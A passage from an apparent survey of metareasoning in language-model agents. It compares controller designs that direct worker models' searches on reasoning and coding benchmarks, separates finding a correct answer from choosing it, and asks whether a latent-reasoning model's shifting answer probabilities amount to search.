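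### A controller with several workers

A developer can add a controller instead of relying on the model to manage its own reasoning. The controller in *MetaCtrl* (2026) reads a single chain of thought at natural breaks. It can let the reasoning continue or add a short instruction to be more concise, skip ahead or finish.

*CoT²-Meta* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) controls the search through a tree of partial solutions. At each step, the controller can extend, drop or repair a branch, return an answer, or decline to answer. It picks branches with a score that includes an exploration bonus much like UCB1's. With the same maximum budget for every method, the system averaged 79.3 across 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.3 for a method based on Monte Carlo tree search, 74.4 for ordinary tree of thoughts and 71.6 for the best of 16 independent answers. Removing the tree, which gives the controller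 several candidates to work with, lowered performance more than removing any other part.

Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, separate the two jobs more completely. Workers do the task itself, either as single calls to a language model or as coding agents that can edit and run programs. The system stores everything they produce. The controller keeps only a short summary of progress, which it rewrites on every cycle, and can look up stored work when it needs to. Each cycle has four stages:

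1. Assess: the controller reads the new results, judges them and updates its summary. In a mathematics problem, it might note that a proof looks sound except for one unproved step.
2. Propose: it lists possible next computations, such as proving that step, checking the rest of the argument or starting again. This stage isn't told how much of the budget remains, so that it does not rule out expensive ideas too early.
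3. Evaluate: it weighs the proposals against the remaining budget and picks one. This is an estimate of the value of computation, made by a language model's judgement instead of a formula.
4. Dispatch: it writes instructions for one or more workers and decides which earlier results each will see, or it stops and submits an answer.

The controller can submit only something already in storage, so it must first have a worker produce any new answer. Stopping is therefore the same kind of action as "return candidate 1" in the rewritten metalevel MDP.

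For comparison, Dahal and colleagues built a *direct control* agent. It has the same language model, workers, possible actions and budget, but chooses each action in a single step while reading the full history of the run. Both controllers' calls to the model count toward the budget, so the test includes the computation used for metareasoning.

On ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The score is the share of hidden tests on which the new program behaves like the original. With GPT-5.5, the four-stage controller scored 71.5%, direct control 63.7%, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, 58.0%. The next table shows the four-stage controller's lead over direct control, in percentage points, at the largest budgets.

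| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 8.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 6.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| LongCoT-mini (problems with many steps) | 9.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| ProgramBench | 1.8 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

All 12 differences favour the four-stage controller, but some are tiny. The 0.4-point difference on LongCoT-mini amounts to two questions out of 507, and there were only 30 olympiad problems.

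The extra control is not worthwhile on small budgets. On ProgramBench with 400 calls to the model, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with the four-stage controller and 62.7% with direct control. GPT-5.5 also scored slightly lower with the four-stage controller at 400 calls. With 1,200 calls, Opus 4.8 scored higher with the four-stage controller (67.2%) than with direct control (65.3%).

Both agents could stop early, so they could do different amounts of work on the same budget. With GPT-5.5, direct control used about 18% of its 1,200 calls, while the four-stage controller used nearly all of them. Some of the four-stage controller's lead may come from making more calls. This probably does not explain the whole lead, because direct control with Opus 4.8 gained only 2.6 points when it roughly doubled its calls, from 376 to 768, on a larger budget.

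On the olympiad proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the four-stage controller's workers produced about twice as many results as direct control's, and the number of times one result fed into another was about ten times as high. Direct control could also have reused earlier work but mostly didn't. Its history sometimes exceeded a million characters, which may have made useful results hard to find. The experiment can't isolate the cause, because the agents differed in the four stages, the short summary and the access to storage all at once.

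### Finding an answer and choosing it

A final score can't distinguish an agent that never finds a correct answer from one that finds it and submits something else. Dahal and colleagues therefore graded the intermediate answers on the three reasoning benchmarks and split the probability of success in two:

Pr(submits a correct answer) = Pr(finds one) × Pr(submits one, given that it found one).

They call the first factor *coverage* and the second *selection*, using "selection" more narrowly than Demski does, to mean only the final choice. An agent with 90% coverage and 80% selection scores 72%, the same as one with 80% coverage and 90% selection, but the first needs to judge its candidates better and the second needs better candidates.

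The four-stage controller improved coverage in most settings. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of runs that contained a correct answer rose by 20 points on the olympiad proofs and by 10 on LongCoT-mini.

Its effect on the final choice was less consistent. Dahal and colleagues compared the agent's submission with a random pick from the results at the end of the longest lines of work. On ARC-AGI-2 with GPT-5.5, the four-stage controller beat the random pick by 11 points and direct control beat it by 3. On LongCoT-mini, the two kinds of control did about equally well by this measure with Opus 4.8, and direct control did slightly better with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison isn't perfectly fair because each agent chooses from its own results, and an agent with only one result at the end can't beat a random pick.

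The Gemini results on LongCoT-mini show most clearly that controlling a search and choosing from its results are separate abilities. Better control raised coverage by 10 points and the score by 9.2, although the agent became no better at choosing from its final results. The reverse is easy to produce with repeated sampling, where replacing the judge can improve the final choice without changing the candidates.

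Good judgement during a run does not guarantee a good final choice either. On the olympiad proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the workers' confidence was higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one 55% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The controller's verdicts favored the correct answer 88% of the time. But on the chess problems in LongCoT-mini, the four-stage controller did worse than direct control. A preliminary look at the runs suggests that extra checking sometimes made it abandon a correct answer, much like overthinking in a single chain.

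Control and selection can therefore improve separately, so better control may not lead to better choices. This does not refute the strong reading of the reduction claim, because a defender can still count submitting an answer as a control action that this agent performs less well than its other control actions.

### Whether a chain of thought is a search

These experiments can count candidates because a program stores each one separately. A single chain of thought is harder to classify. If it gives one answer and later replaces it with another, the model may have compared the two and kept the better one. It may also have corrected a single answer repeatedly, as gradient descent moves a single point, without comparing the new answer with the old one. The text may not show which happened, because the reasoning a model writes down can differ from the computation that produces its answer.

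*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) avoids this difficulty by studying a model that reasons without writing out its reasoning. The model has 3.5 billion parameters and passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. It can answer after any pass, so Cui and Ye could read off the probability of each answer at every step. They used 260 four-option multiple-choice questions.

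At first the model gave the options roughly equal probabilities. One option then became the most probable, but in 32% of cases the model later switched to another and kept it. The abandoned option was usually the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. Asked what starfish are, for example, the model first favoured "fish" and then changed to "echinoderm". It also took longer to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

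Cui and Ye conclude that the model searches, but their measurements also fit a feedback loop that repeatedly corrects one internal state. We would expect the probabilities to be even at the start, before the model has worked anything out, and the question supplies the four candidates. The probabilities show which option is ahead at each step, but not whether the network evaluates the options separately and compares the results.

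A more direct test would be to alter what a model has worked out about one candidate answer, leave the rest of its reasoning alone, and see whether its final choice changes as it would if the model were comparing candidates. In the chess example, changing the stored value of move B partway through made the program choose A, because its choice depended on comparing the two values. Accuracy, length and changes of answer can't distinguish comparing stored candidates from repeatedly correcting one answer, because both can produce the same results on all three.
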